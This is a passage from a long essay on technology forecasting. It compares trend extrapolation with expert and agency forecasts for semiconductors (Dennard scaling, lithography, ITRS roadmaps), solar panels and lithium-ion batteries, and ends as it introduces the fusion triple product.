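| Energy per switch | × 0.36 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Heat per area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

While voltage fell, chipmakers could double the number of transistors and make each one 1.4 times as fast without producing more heat. Once voltage stopped falling, the same improvement doubled the heat.

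Supply voltage stopped falling because transistors leak current when they are off. Below the threshold voltage at which a transistor turns on, the current fades gradually instead of stopping. At room temperature, it falls at best by a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts. At that rate, cutting the threshold from 0.40 to 0.28 volts, as one generation of Dennard scaling requires, raises the leakage a hundredfold. The 60-millivolt limit depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't lower it. Across a billion transistors, the leakage becomes a large part of the chip's power use, so designers had to keep the threshold up, and the supply voltage with it.

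Dennard's paper had pointed out that this part of the transistor's behaviour does not scale, so engineers knew of the obstacle thirty years before it stopped them. They did not know when it would start to matter, or whether somebody would have found a way round it by then.

The planners did foresee a different limit on clock speed. A signal has to pass through a chain of logic gates within one tick of the clock. Up to 2000, clock speed had doubled every generation, partly because transistors got faster and partly because designers kept shortening the chain. The chain could not get much shorter, so in 2001 the planners stopped counting on further shortening. They projected that clock speed would rise only as fast as transistor speed, by about 17% a year in the later years of the table, to reach 28.8 GHz in 2016.

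The clock-speed forecasts left out heat, although the same 2001 document includes a warning that within 15 years a fast processor's power could exceed what its package could handle by a factor of 25. In 2005, a year after Intel cancelled its planned 4 GHz processor, the planners still extended the 17% annual growth to 2022. They did not add a power limit until 2007, when they capped chips at about 200 watts and cut growth to 8%. This gave forecasts of 9.2 GHz for 2016 and 14.3 GHz for 2022. A later edition cut the rate again, to about 4%.

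Even the corrected forecasts were too high. In 2022 the fastest PC processors ran at just under 6 GHz, and only in short bursts. After the trend broke, the planners assumed that clock speed would keep rising at about half its previous rate, and the 2005 roadmap had it doubling in less than five years. Intel's fastest processors reached 3.8 GHz in 2004 and 6.2 GHz in 2024, a rise of about 2.5% a year, which would take 28 years to double the speed.

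Density kept rising because it did not depend on voltage. Each new transistor took half the space of the last one even if it was no faster, and makers used the extra room to put several processors on one chip. Only programs that could split their work into parallel parts benefited from the added processors. HPCwire quoted Tom Conte, then president of the IEEE Computer Society, as telling an interviewer that since 2005 "we've been getting more transistors but they're really not all that much better". Heat also limits how many transistors can switch at once, so the 2015 ITRS treated the share of a chip in use as a separate constraint.

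After the break, a forecast's accuracy depended heavily on which figure the forecaster had plotted. People had used "Moore's law" for transistor counts, memory density and processor speed, since all three had risen together for decades. A forecast in 2001, based on Moore's law, that a single processor would be 17 times as fast by 2016 would have been far too high, though the same forecast for the number of transistors would have been much too low.

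The two problems also differed in how many possible solutions they had. Many compounds could serve as the gate insulator, and chipmakers could stretch the silicon while they searched. A much faster clock required either a lower threshold voltage or a cheap way to remove far more heat. Gwern lists this case, where every method relies on the same hard step, as an exception to his rule that obstacles give way. Forecasters could have recognized it without foreseeing the whole technical path, but only if they asked why the voltage was falling.

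### Optical lithography and its predicted end

Chipmakers draw circuits by shining light through a stencil onto a coated wafer, and a light wave can only draw lines so fine. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, collected predictions of when this would stop working. The finest line is

$$R = k_1\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $NA$ the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and $k_1$ a constant that reflects the lens and the light-sensitive coating. In the late 1970s engineers took $k_1$ to be 1 and thought that 240 nanometres was about the shortest practical wavelength.

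They also had a reason to limit the width of the lens, since a wider lens has a shallower depth of focus, $0.5\lambda/NA^2$. Chipmakers wanted this depth to be three times the width of the finest line, $\lambda/NA$, because wafers are never perfectly flat. That requirement gives a numerical aperture ($NA$) of 0.167, so at a wavelength of 240 nanometres the finest line would be 240/0.167, or about 1,440 nanometres, wide. On that basis the industry expected X-rays or electron beams to take over before the end of the 1980s, and IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography.

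The formula was right, but nearly every value the engineers put into it was wrong. Lens makers reached apertures above 0.4. Chipmakers learned to work with much less depth of focus. Better coatings brought $k_1$ down to 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in laboratories. By 1994 the experts had moved the limit to about 200 nanometres and expected to reach it in three or four years. They were wrong about the limit again. Machines that use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and water between lens and wafer now have an aperture of 1.35, and with a $k_1$ of about 0.28 they draw lines 40 nanometres wide. Chipmakers can make even finer lines by exposing the same layer several times.

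Henderson concludes that a technology's limits depend on its components, its users and the technologies around it as well as on physics. Engineers had wrongly treated users' current needs and lenses' current performance as fixed. She chose this case because it was surprising, so it can't show how often predicted limits hold. But it does suggest checking whether a predicted limit depends on habits or current practice that somebody could change. The lithography limit did, while the 60-millivolt limit depends only on temperature and constants of nature.

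Extreme ultraviolet lithography, the replacement for ordinary light, uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and arrived later than anyone planned. The planners of 2001 expected to need it or a rival for 45-nanometre lines, around 2010, and Doering thought a commercial machine might be ready by 2008 or earlier. Engineers struggled for years to build a bright enough light source, and the machines entered mass production only around 2019. Chipmakers kept the trend going in the meantime with repeated exposures, which cost more because each needs extra steps.

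A forecaster who extended the line-width trend in 2001, without knowing which method would succeed, would have done far better than one who predicted when the machine that was supposed to sustain the trend would arrive.

Other forecasts in the 2001 roadmap were less accurate. The planners expected factories to switch to silicon wafers 450 millimetres across in about 2013, but the industry still uses 300-millimetre wafers. They expected new transistors with a gate on more than one side by about 2007, and Intel introduced them in 2011. They also expected the gate to shrink to 9 nanometres by 2016. By then, generation names such as "16 nm" and "14 nm" no longer matched any measurement on the chip, and phone chips sold under those two names in 2016 had gates of about 34 nanometres, according to SemiWiki.

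In the 2015 edition the planners finally forecast that gates would stop shrinking by 2021, because making them smaller would no longer be economical (*Transistors may stop shrinking in five years*, Physics Today, 2016). They expected makers to raise density by stacking transistors vertically instead. Gates have indeed settled at somewhat more than ten nanometres. Makers of flash memory now stack hundreds of layers, but processors still have a single layer of transistors. The planners also expected the next transistor design, with the gate wrapped all the way round the channel, in about 2019. Samsung began making it in 2022 and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2025.

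### A forecast or a target

Moore's law may have held for so long partly because the industry believed in it. A new lithography machine is useless until chemists have a coating for it, and neither the machine's maker nor the chemists want to spend money years before chipmakers are ready to buy. Having everybody expect the same date solves this problem. Spencer and Seidel report that many organisations used the roadmap to set their own development plans and investment priorities.

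Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody was planning their business around his 1975 forecast. Mollick thinks this changed around 1980, when the industry settled on a few standard products and methods and foreign competition became fierce. Every producer of memory chips then knew what its rivals would be selling in three years and had to match it. He sees Moore's law as a series of different laws that Moore and others revised as the industry changed, and that only later became a target for firms.

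Chipmakers reached the line widths in the 1994 roadmap about three years early, since each company hoped to beat the others to the next generation. They missed the targets for clock speed, voltage and wafer size, which were in the same tables and had the same backing, so the shared target did not set the pace by itself. A target can get companies to invest on time and to search several routes at once, which probably explains much of the steadiness of the line-width trend and why the red cells for the gate insulator turned white so nearly on schedule. But it could not create a route where physics allowed none, or make companies buy a wafer size that they did not think was worth the money.

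This limits how far the record applies to other technologies. The semiconductor record supports extending another technology's trend without a known technical path mainly when companies are competing to stay on that trend and have budgeted for it, so such a forecast is partly a forecast of their spending.

### The rising cost of each doubling

That spending grew much faster than wages. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, adds up the research budgets of the chipmakers and their suppliers and divides the total by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. From 1971 to 2014 that number rose 18-fold, while transistor counts grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year. The growth rate per researcher therefore fell by nearly 7% a year.

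Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, so on average each doubling needed about 14% more research than the last. If the industry had stopped increasing its research effort when doublings took two years, the next ten would have taken about 45 years instead of 20. The growth in transistor counts, which looks steady on a graph, would have slowed as soon as research spending stopped growing.

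The planners wrote in 2001 that most people in the industry could hardly imagine affording another 15 years of such increases in factory costs. Doering expected progress to end when it cost more than it was worth, before engineers ran out of ideas. SemiWiki counts 19 companies developing the most advanced factories in 2001 and four in 2016, one of which, GlobalFoundries, stopped in 2018. Research on this scale now depends on very few customers and firms, so the trend is easier to interrupt than it was.

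### Density and cost in 2025 and 2026

The 2015 roadmap still set a target of halving chip area every two to three years, with the cost of a finished chip falling by 35 to 40%. The industry has not kept up that pace. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its "5 nm" process in 2020, "3 nm" at the end of 2022 and "2 nm" in late 2025. By the company's own figures, the density of a typical mixed chip rose by about 30% from "5 nm" to "3 nm" and 15% from "3 nm" to "2 nm". Together, these steps raised density by a factor of about 1.5 in five and a half years, while doubling every two years would have raised it by a factor of nearly 7. Logic circuits shrank more than this, but the memory cells that fill much of a processor hardly shrank at all between "5 nm" and "3 nm".

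Growth in the number of transistors in a finished product has slowed less, because makers now join several pieces of silicon in one package. Nvidia's leading AI processor had 80 billion transistors in 2022 and 208 billion in 2024, but the later one joins two chips made on much the same process. Adding silicon this way increases the number of transistors without making each one cheaper.

The trend in cost has changed most. For decades the planners assumed that a 29% annual fall in the cost of each transistor drove the whole industry. TSMC does not publish its prices, but press reports put a "2 nm" wafer at around $30,000, against about $20,000 for "3 nm". Since the newer wafer costs 50% more and is only 15% denser, each transistor costs about 30% more. Manufacturing costs have probably risen less than that, because heavy demand lets TSMC charge high prices. Still, forecasts that use the old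 rate to predict cheaper computing, as some AI forecasts do, extend a trend that has already ended for the newest chips.

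## Solar panels and batteries, trend lines against expert forecasts

Chipmakers spent heavily to meet their own forecasts, but the most influential forecasts of solar power came from people who didn't make solar panels, mostly international agencies, academic modellers and groups of experts. A trend line drawn at the time would usually have been more accurate, so people who favour extending curves often cite solar panels and lithium-ion batteries.

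### One doubling of solar production

A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money. By 2013 it cost 82 cents, about 2,330 times less after inflation. Farmer and Lafond estimate that the cost has fallen by an average of about 10% a year since 1980.

Under Wright's law, the yearly fall depends on the learning rate and on how often cumulative production doubles. *Probabilistic Techno-Economic Assessment of Medium-Scale Photoelectrochemical Fuel Generation Plants* gives silicon panels a learning rate of 25% over 40 years and 32% from 2006 to 2020. Our World in Data's figure was 20%. At a learning rate of 25%, one doubling from the 2019 capacity, to about 1,157 gigawatts, should bring the 2019 price of 37.7 cents per watt down to

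$$0.377 \times (1 - 0.25) \approx 0.28$$

or 28 cents. A rate of 20% gives 30 cents and a rate of 32% gives 26. The world reached that capacity in 2023, so the 25% rate implies a fall of about 7% a year over those four years. In the 2010s capacity had doubled every 2.4 years. At that pace, a learning rate of 32% means a fall of about 15% a year.

Prices fell much further than any of these rates implies. By late 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for about 10 cents a watt, whereas even a 32% learning rate gives 17 cents after two doublings. They had built far more capacity than buyers needed, and many sold at a loss. Shortages can also push prices up, as in early 2021, when Quartz reported that polysilicon, the purified silicon that panels are made from, had become scarce. Prices therefore reflect gluts and shortages as well as progress, and a forecaster who starts from a year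 of glut will set the whole line too low.

The world installed roughly 600 gigawatts of solar in 2024, about as much as in all the years up to 2019 combined, and somewhat more in 2025. In April 2026 China ended a 9% tax rebate on exported panels, which raises the price for foreign buyers.

### Agencies, experts and trend lines

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, publishes scenarios every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares the solar scenarios in successive editions with actual installations. Each edition showed yearly installations levelling off at about the time it came out, but they kept growing.

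Assuming that annual additions will stay constant soon leads to a large error when they are growing. The world had about 40 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2010, including 17 added that year. If it had kept adding 17 a year, it would have had about 210 gigawatts in 2020, but it had more than 700.

The agency does not call its scenarios forecasts. Its main scenario starts from the policies that governments have adopted or announced, and around 2010 many governments planned to cut their solar subsidies. This is a fair defence of any one edition but a weaker defence of the whole series, because new support kept replacing the old, and after several years the agency could have allowed for that.

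Cost projections were also too pessimistic. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams using integrated assessment models, which simulate energy, the economy and the climate together and inform the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year.

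| Yearly fall in cost from 2010 | Rate | Cost in 2020 (2010 = 100) | Years for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model projection | 2.6% | 77 | 26 |
| Limit that no projection reached | 6% | 54 | 11 |
| Long-run solar trend, extended | 10% | 35 | 7 |
| What happened | 15% | 20 | 4 |

Somebody waiting for solar to become half as expensive would have expected to wait until 2036 on the average projection and until 2017 on the trend line. It happened around 2014. The trend line was also too pessimistic, with a 2020 cost 1.8 times the true one, but the average projection was nearly four times too high. (The 10% describes panels and solar electricity, so applying it to whole installations is rough.)

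Many of the models include experience curves in the form of Wright's law, but their builders also limit how fast a technology can spread and set floor costs, below which its cost can never fall. Without such constraints, a model that minimizes cost using all future prices would project solar panels being built faster than anybody could build them in reality. Way and colleagues plotted the floor costs that modellers used between 1997 and 2020 and found that actual costs had repeatedly fallen below them. They know of no evidence for such floors. Early data give almost no indication of where a floor cost is, just as they give almost none of where the ceiling of a fitted S-curve is.

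The comparison favours trend models in one way, because Way and colleagues applied Wright's law to actual later production, as in the earlier back-tests, while the modellers had to project production. A model that underestimates production will also overestimate cost. But Way and colleagues cite a 2010 forecast that used plain Wright's law and came far closer to the 2020 cost than any agency or model projection of the time.

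Nagy and colleagues made a similar forecast with data that ended in 2009. They extended an exponential trend and got 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for household solar power in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. Solar had been getting more expensive in the last years of their data because materials cost more, so they were assuming that the old trend would resume, as industry experts also expected, and it did. In 2020 new large solar farms produced power for just under 6 cents on average, though power from household systems usually cost more.

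### Asking the experts

In an expert elicitation, researchers interview specialists or send them a questionnaire, and ask for a range of possible future costs as well as a best guess. The answers depend partly on the format. Solar experts interviewed in person, for example, have given lower cost estimates for 2030 than those who answered online.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with those of four trend models, some based on Wright's law and others on Moore's law. They checked forecasts made from various past years against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later. The trend models did better overall. A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the true value nine times out of ten, and the models' ranges contained it much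 more often than the experts' did. The models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a research centre that one of the researchers works with.

Both methods were too pessimistic for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the cause was a change across the whole energy sector, as many governments introduced supportive policies in the same years. If so, the results for the six technologies are not independent. The researchers also warn against concluding that models beat experts in most cases, and some of the ranges the experts gave did include the true cost.

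Gambhir, a researcher interviewed by Quartz, thinks concern for their reputations makes experts cautious. He said that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost in ten years. That is 15% a year, the rate at which the cost of solar installations fell in the 2010s.

Expert forecasts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Experts were too pessimistic about solar power, but in both cases the trend in past costs pointed in the right direction, since solar power had been getting cheaper and nuclear power more expensive.

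*Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many projections for solar and batteries are still too pessimistic.

### Silicon and its expected successors

Wright's law did not predict which technical changes would make panels cheaper, and many engineers guessed wrong. From the 1970s they expected thin films to replace ordinary silicon. Manufacturers make silicon panels by growing very pure silicon into blocks and sawing these into wafers, which turns much of an expensive material into dust. A thin film is a layer of another light-absorbing material, such as cadmium telluride, deposited directly onto glass. When the price of polysilicon, the purified silicon used in ordinary panels, rose above $400 a kilogram in 2008, investors put large sums into thin-film companies. By the end of 2011 the price had fallen to about $30, and Solyndra, an American thin-film maker with a $535 million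 federal loan guarantee, had gone bankrupt.

According to the *Probabilistic Techno-Economic Assessment*, thin films got cheaper at a learning rate of 30% from 2006 to 2020, against 32% for silicon. But silicon sold in far larger volumes. In 2020 manufacturers produced 6.1 gigawatts of cadmium telluride panels and 0.2 gigawatts of amorphous silicon, another thin film, while the world installed around 140 gigawatts of solar.

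Silicon makers cut their costs with thinner wafers, better saws, bigger factories and more efficient cells. Researchers in Australia had built one of the more efficient cell designs in the 1980s, thirty years before it became standard. In 1990 nobody could have listed the steps to panels at ten cents a watt, though some of them already existed in laboratories. Way and colleagues conclude that the unit cost of such technologies is predictable even when the innovations that lower it are not. A forecaster who plotted the price of solar panels in general didn't have to choose between silicon and thin films.

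In 1975 the United States started a programme to bring the price of solar panels down to 50 cents a watt, in 1975 money, by about 1985. The price reached that level around 2010, some 25 years late. Planners assumed that factories would be making 500 megawatts of panels a year by the target date, but in 1985 the whole world made about 20. The government had cut its support for solar in the early 1980s, and few buyers wanted panels at the prices of the time. Under Wright's law, a production shortfall that large has to delay the fall in price.

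A later target was too cautious. In 2011 the US Department of Energy aimed for large solar farms to produce unsubsidised power at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour by 2020, and in 2017 it announced that the industry had already met the target. By then subsidies in Germany, China and elsewhere had created the market that was missing in 1985.

### Battery price and energy density

Lithium-ion batteries went on sale in 1991 and have improved in several ways at very different speeds. Ziegler and Trancik (2021), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, assembled 25 series of cell prices and a database of 1,716 individual cells. They tracked price per unit of energy stored, along with two measures of how much energy a cell holds for its size or weight:

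| Measure | 1991 | 2018 | Change | Doubling or halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real price per kilowatt-hour (1991 = 100) | 100 | about 3 | 33 times cheaper | 5 years |
| Energy per litre | 200 Wh | over 700 Wh | 3.5 times | 15 years |
| Energy per kilogram | 80 Wh | over 250 Wh | 3.1 times | 16 years |

When batteries will be good enough therefore depends on their use. A battery that stores solar power for the evening can be heavy, so only its price and lifespan matter, and price halves about every five years. An electric airliner has to lift its battery, so energy per kilogram matters too. If that keeps improving at its old rate, it won't double from its 2018 level until about 2034, however cheap batteries become.

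Even the past rate of price decline is uncertain. The 25 series gave yearly falls from 4.8% to 23%, depending on the type of cell, the years covered and whether prices were adjusted for inflation. When Ziegler and Trancik extended the series that earlier researchers had used, the forecast date for cells at $75 per kilowatt-hour varied by nearly 20 years, and the date for $20 varied by nearly 30. This spread comes from disagreement about the past and does not include the future error that the back-test formula describes. Their own combined series gives a fall of 13% a year from 1992 to 2016 and a learning rate of about 20%.

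They also combined price and energy density by dividing the price per kilowatt-hour by the energy per litre. On that measure, batteries improved by 17% a year, compared with 13% for price alone, and the learning rate rose from 20% to 27%. Manufacturers may have used part of their progress to make cells smaller for phones and laptops instead of even cheaper. The exact size of the gain is less certain, because the calculation weights price and density equally and uses an average price but the density of nearly the best cells on sale.

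*Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) breaks down the fall in cell costs between the late 1990s and early 2010s. About 38% came from packing more charge into the electrodes, which spreads the cost of a cell over more energy. Cheaper materials for the cathode, the positive electrode, contributed 18%, and lower non-material costs contributed 14%. No single change accounts for most of the fall. In *Behind the price drops in lithium-ion batteries* (pv magazine, 2021), Trancik said there were "so many variables that people were working on".

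### The price rises of 2022 and 2026

The research firm BloombergNEF has surveyed the price of complete battery packs every year since 2010, and has recorded two rises. The survey adjusts earlier prices for inflation each time, so the yearly changes in this table differ a little from what the published prices imply:

| Survey | Average pack price per kWh | Real change on the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $132 | −6% |
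| 2022 | $151 | +7% |
| 2023 | $139 | −14% |
| 2024 | $115 | −20% |
| 2025 | $108 | −8% |
| 2026 | $117 | +5% |

Battery prices rose in 2022 mainly because raw materials became more expensive. The price of lithium had risen roughly tenfold in two years because mines couldn't expand as fast as electric car sales. Lithium then became cheap again, and Chinese manufacturers, which had more factories than they needed, cut their prices. Prices fell in 2025 because of the same overcapacity and a shift to cheaper lithium iron phosphate cells, which contain no cobalt or nickel (BloombergNEF, *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour*, 2025).

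The 2026 rise had several causes. Kothari (2026), in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up*, reports that demand for stationary storage raised the price of those packs by 23%, to $89, while the price of electric car packs rose only 2%, to $104. Tariffs and more local production raised the North American average by 16%, to $145, compared with $88 in China. The price fell in Europe. Lu (2026), in *Global Storage Battery Pack Prices Rise 23%*, from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that some iron phosphate cells were in short supply and that raw materials cost more. China also cut its export tax rebate on batteries from 9% to 6% in April and introduced a 2% consumption tax in September. BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027.

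BloombergNEF did not predict the rise. In December 2025 it forecast that battery prices would fall 3% in 2026, to $105, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025). Adjusted for a year's inflation, the forecast was about 8% too low. An error of that size is ordinary, since the yearly noise that Farmer and Lafond found for solar modules was about twice as large.

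In December 2021 BloombergNEF thought the average price could drop below $100 by 2024, as Energy-Storage.news reported in *BloombergNEF* (2021). The average in the 2024 survey was $115, but American consumer prices rose by about 16% in those three years, so $100 in 2021 money was $116 in 2024. If the forecast was in constant dollars, as the surveys are, it was almost exactly right, despite an unforeseen price rise in between. Inflation also makes a round number such as $100 a poor threshold. Carmakers treated it as the point at which electric cars would cost no more than petrol cars, and inflation has raised that point every year since.

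The decline has slowed since 2021. Packs were 89% cheaper in 2021 than in 2010, a fall of about 18% a year. In 2026 they were 92% cheaper than in 2010, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026), so the fall since 2021 has averaged only about 6% a year. Evelina Stoikou of BloombergNEF told Kothari that steep drops are typical of an industry's early years. She expects slower falls from now on, and thinks market swings rarely change the trend over five or ten years.

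Five years that included two shocks are not enough to tell whether the slowdown is permanent or temporary. This matters for the forecast, because battery pack prices would reach $60 in about 2030 at the old rate of decline but not until about 2037 at the recent rate.

### Promises tied to a breakthrough

In November 2012 the US Department of Energy announced $120 million for the Joint Center for Energy Storage Research, a new research centre led by Argonne National Laboratory. The centre's goal was a battery with five times the energy density at a fifth of the cost, within five years. Its researchers planned to achieve this with chemistries other than lithium-ion, such as magnesium and lithium-sulphur.

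At the rates that Ziegler and Trancik measured, a fivefold gain in energy density takes about 35 years, and a fall in price to a fifth takes about 11. No battery with both improvements existed in 2017, though ordinary lithium-ion packs had become about 70% cheaper since 2012. The department renewed the centre's funding the next year. Lithium-ion packs reached a fifth of their 2012 price around 2020, eight years after the announcement, without the kind of new chemistry the centre was looking for. Their energy density is still far below five times its 2012 level.

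The forecast arrival dates of solid-state batteries have slipped repeatedly. These cells replace the flammable liquid between the electrodes with a solid, which should allow a pure lithium metal electrode and so a lighter battery. In 2017 Toyota aimed to sell cars with them in the early 2020s. It later gave a date of 2025, and by 2023 it was giving 2027 or 2028. QuantumScape, an American company that went public in 2020, planned to begin commercial production in 2024 but did not. In December 2025 BloombergNEF still listed solid-state electrolytes among the technologies that would lower prices in the future, according to TaiyangNews' *BloombergNEF* (2025).

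Both promises depended on a single route that had to meet several demands at once. A solid-state cell has to be light, durable, quick to charge and cheap to make, and failing on any of these keeps it out of cars. The price trend could continue through a better cathode, a cheaper source of lithium or a faster coating machine, and if one of these was late, another could make up for it. The battery record supports this argument, which Gwern makes about alternative routes. But these two promises are well known partly because they ran late, so they cannot show how often named breakthroughs fail. The lithium-ion battery was itself a laboratory breakthrough before 1991.

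### Why these trends held

Solar panels and battery cells are small, and factories make enormous numbers of them. At about 500 watts each, the panels installed in 2024 numbered over a billion. The world has built fewer than 700 nuclear power reactors, and doubling that experience would take as many again. A panel maker can try a new process on one production line and drop it within weeks if it fails, while the designer of a very large machine, such as a nuclear reactor or a fusion machine, may wait ten years for the result.

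Small units also cost less each, so more people can afford the risk of buying one that disappoints them. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* gives this as the reason that solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars can spread faster than centralised technologies. It adds that their growth is harder to project because it depends on conditions that vary by country.

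Meng and colleagues also forecast 2030 costs for ten technologies. The trend models gave lower costs than the experts did for the more modular technologies and higher costs for the less modular ones.

For technologies with no cost record, unit type may be the best evidence. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Sievert and others, 2024) describes a method based on expert judgment. Experts judge future costs badly, so the researchers instead ask them how complex a technology's parts are and how much each site needs its own design, which they judge well. The researchers use the answers to place the technology among others with known learning rates. When they checked the method against solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83% to 100%.

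Size and volume alone don't guarantee falling costs, as bicycles and fridges show. Way and colleagues stress that the inflation-adjusted cost of the great majority of technologies has stayed roughly constant. For example, companies have captured and stored carbon dioxide commercially for fifty years without it getting cheaper. Solar panels and batteries are among the exceptions, and a forecaster doesn't yet know whether a new technology will be one.

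Demand also grew before the price justified it. Phone and laptop buyers supported early lithium-ion cells because they would pay a lot for a light battery. Rooftop solar had no similar buyers, so governments created them. Japan began subsidising household systems in 1994, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed owners a high price for their power for twenty years. Without such buyers, solar might have repeated its experience of the 1980s. Extending the solar curve in 2000 therefore depended on politics as well as engineering, much as extending Moore's law depended on chipmakers' budgets.

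### Whether production was the cause

Increased production may not have been the main reason batteries got cheaper. According to pv magazine, Ziegler and colleagues estimated that research and development accounted for 54% of the fall in battery costs, economies of scale for 30%, and learning by doing, the improvement that workers and managers make through practice, for only 2%. Wright's law is also called the learning curve, after learning by doing.

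Ziegler and Trancik fitted the battery price to the date, to cumulative production and to the cumulative number of patents. All three fitted well because they had risen together for 25 years, so the price data cannot show which of them explains the fall in price. Each doubling of the cumulative number of patents went with a 40% fall in price.

Way and colleagues use experience to forecast costs because it is easy to measure and goes along with things that lower them, such as research and general effort, though they accept that experience does not lower costs directly. Production can also lead to research, because companies that sell more batteries have more money for laboratories and more reason to fund them. A subsidy for buyers may therefore lower costs even if practice on the factory floor contributes almost nothing. The German and Japanese subsidies are some evidence for this, because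 they raised production when solar power was too expensive to sell without support, and prices fell afterwards.

The reason costs fall still affects what happens to them when conditions change. Economies of scale depend on annual output, so they stop lowering costs when output stops growing, even though cumulative production keeps rising. Research can continue in a shrinking market if someone funds it. *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects* separates learning from the gains of building larger units and projects, and limits how large they can get. A forecaster also has to decide whose experience counts. In *The structure of technological learning*, which studies machines that make hydrogen from water, equally defensible assumptions about whether experience in one country or with one design lowers costs for another gave materially different costs at the same learning rate.

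None of this mattered much to the forecast date while production grew steadily, because every candidate cause was growing too. That period may be ending for solar. Solar energy use grew by an average of 44% a year for thirty years, but solar panels already produced about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024. Three more doublings would bring that to more than half of the electricity the world uses now. If growth in cumulative production slows to 10% a year, a doubling takes seven years instead of two, and a learning rate of 25% lowers the cost by only 4% a year.

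Under Moore's law, the cost of solar would keep falling 10% a year regardless, and Way and colleagues mention some evidence that progress does not slow when a technology saturates its market. Solar will halve in cost in about seven years if its cost depends on time, or in about seventeen if it depends on production.

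## Fusion, a performance trend that stalled before it brought power

Solar and battery makers kept their costs falling by selling more and more of a small product. Fusion researchers had no product to sell, but the performance of their machines rose faster than Moore's law for a quarter of a century. The trend stopped in the mid-1990s, when the best machine reached about a sixth of the performance a power plant needs. No machine of that type has beaten the record since, even though physicists largely knew what to build next.

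### The triple product and energy gain

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. The easiest fuel to use is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so engineers have to heat the fuel until it becomes a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons. Researchers give its temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV). One keV is about 11.6 million °C, and a reactor would run at 10 to 20 keV.

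No solid container can hold such a plasma, so a tokamak holds it in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. In laser fusion, pulses of light crush a pellet of fuel so quickly that it burns before it can fly apart. The energy gain $Q$ is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy delivered to the plasma or pellet. Scientific breakeven is $Q = 1$. Ignition is the point at which the fusion reactions keep the plasma hot without outside heating.

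The triple product measures how close a plasma is to these conditions. It multiplies the density $n$, the temperature $T$ and the energy confinement time $\tau$, which is roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if the heating stopped. A cubic metre of plasma stores heat of $3nT$ and so loses $3nT/\tau$ every second. An equal mix of deuterium and tritium produces fusion power of $\frac{1}{4}n^2\langle\sigma v\rangle\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the energy per reaction and $\langle\sigma v\rangle$ is the reactivity, which depends on temperature. Neutrons carry four fifths of that power out of the plasma. Helium nuclei carry the other fifth and stay inside, where they heat the fuel. The outside heating adds a further $1/Q$ of the fusion power. In a steady plasma the heating equals the loss:

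$$\left(\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{Q}\right)\frac{n^2\langle\sigma v\rangle\varepsilon}{4} = \frac{3nT}{\tau}$$

Solving for the triple product gives

$$nT\tau = \frac{12\,T^2}{\left(\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{Q}\right)\langle\sigma v\rangle\,\varepsilon}$$

At 15 keV this comes to about $5\times10^{20}$ keV·s/m³ for $Q=1$, $19\times10^{20}$ for $Q=10$ and $28\times10^{20}$ for ignition, so an about sixfold rise in the triple product takes a machine from breakeven to ignition. Real tokamaks need more, because researchers quote the values at the centre, where the plasma is hottest and densest, and because impurities cool the plasma. Wurzel (2019), in *Measuring Progress in Fusion Energy*, puts the level for a power plant at about $5\times10^{21}$, and breakeven in a tokamak is near $10^{21}$.

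The British engineer John Lawson worked out the first such conditions in 1955, for a reactor with a gain of 2. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, prefer the plural "Lawson criteria" because there are separate requirements for temperature and for density times confinement time. A machine can make up for low density with a longer confinement time, but not for the wrong temperature. MagLIF, an American experiment that crushes magnetised fuel, passed $10^{21}$ in 2018 but was still far from breakeven because its fuel was only at 2.6 keV.

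### The record from 1969 to 1995

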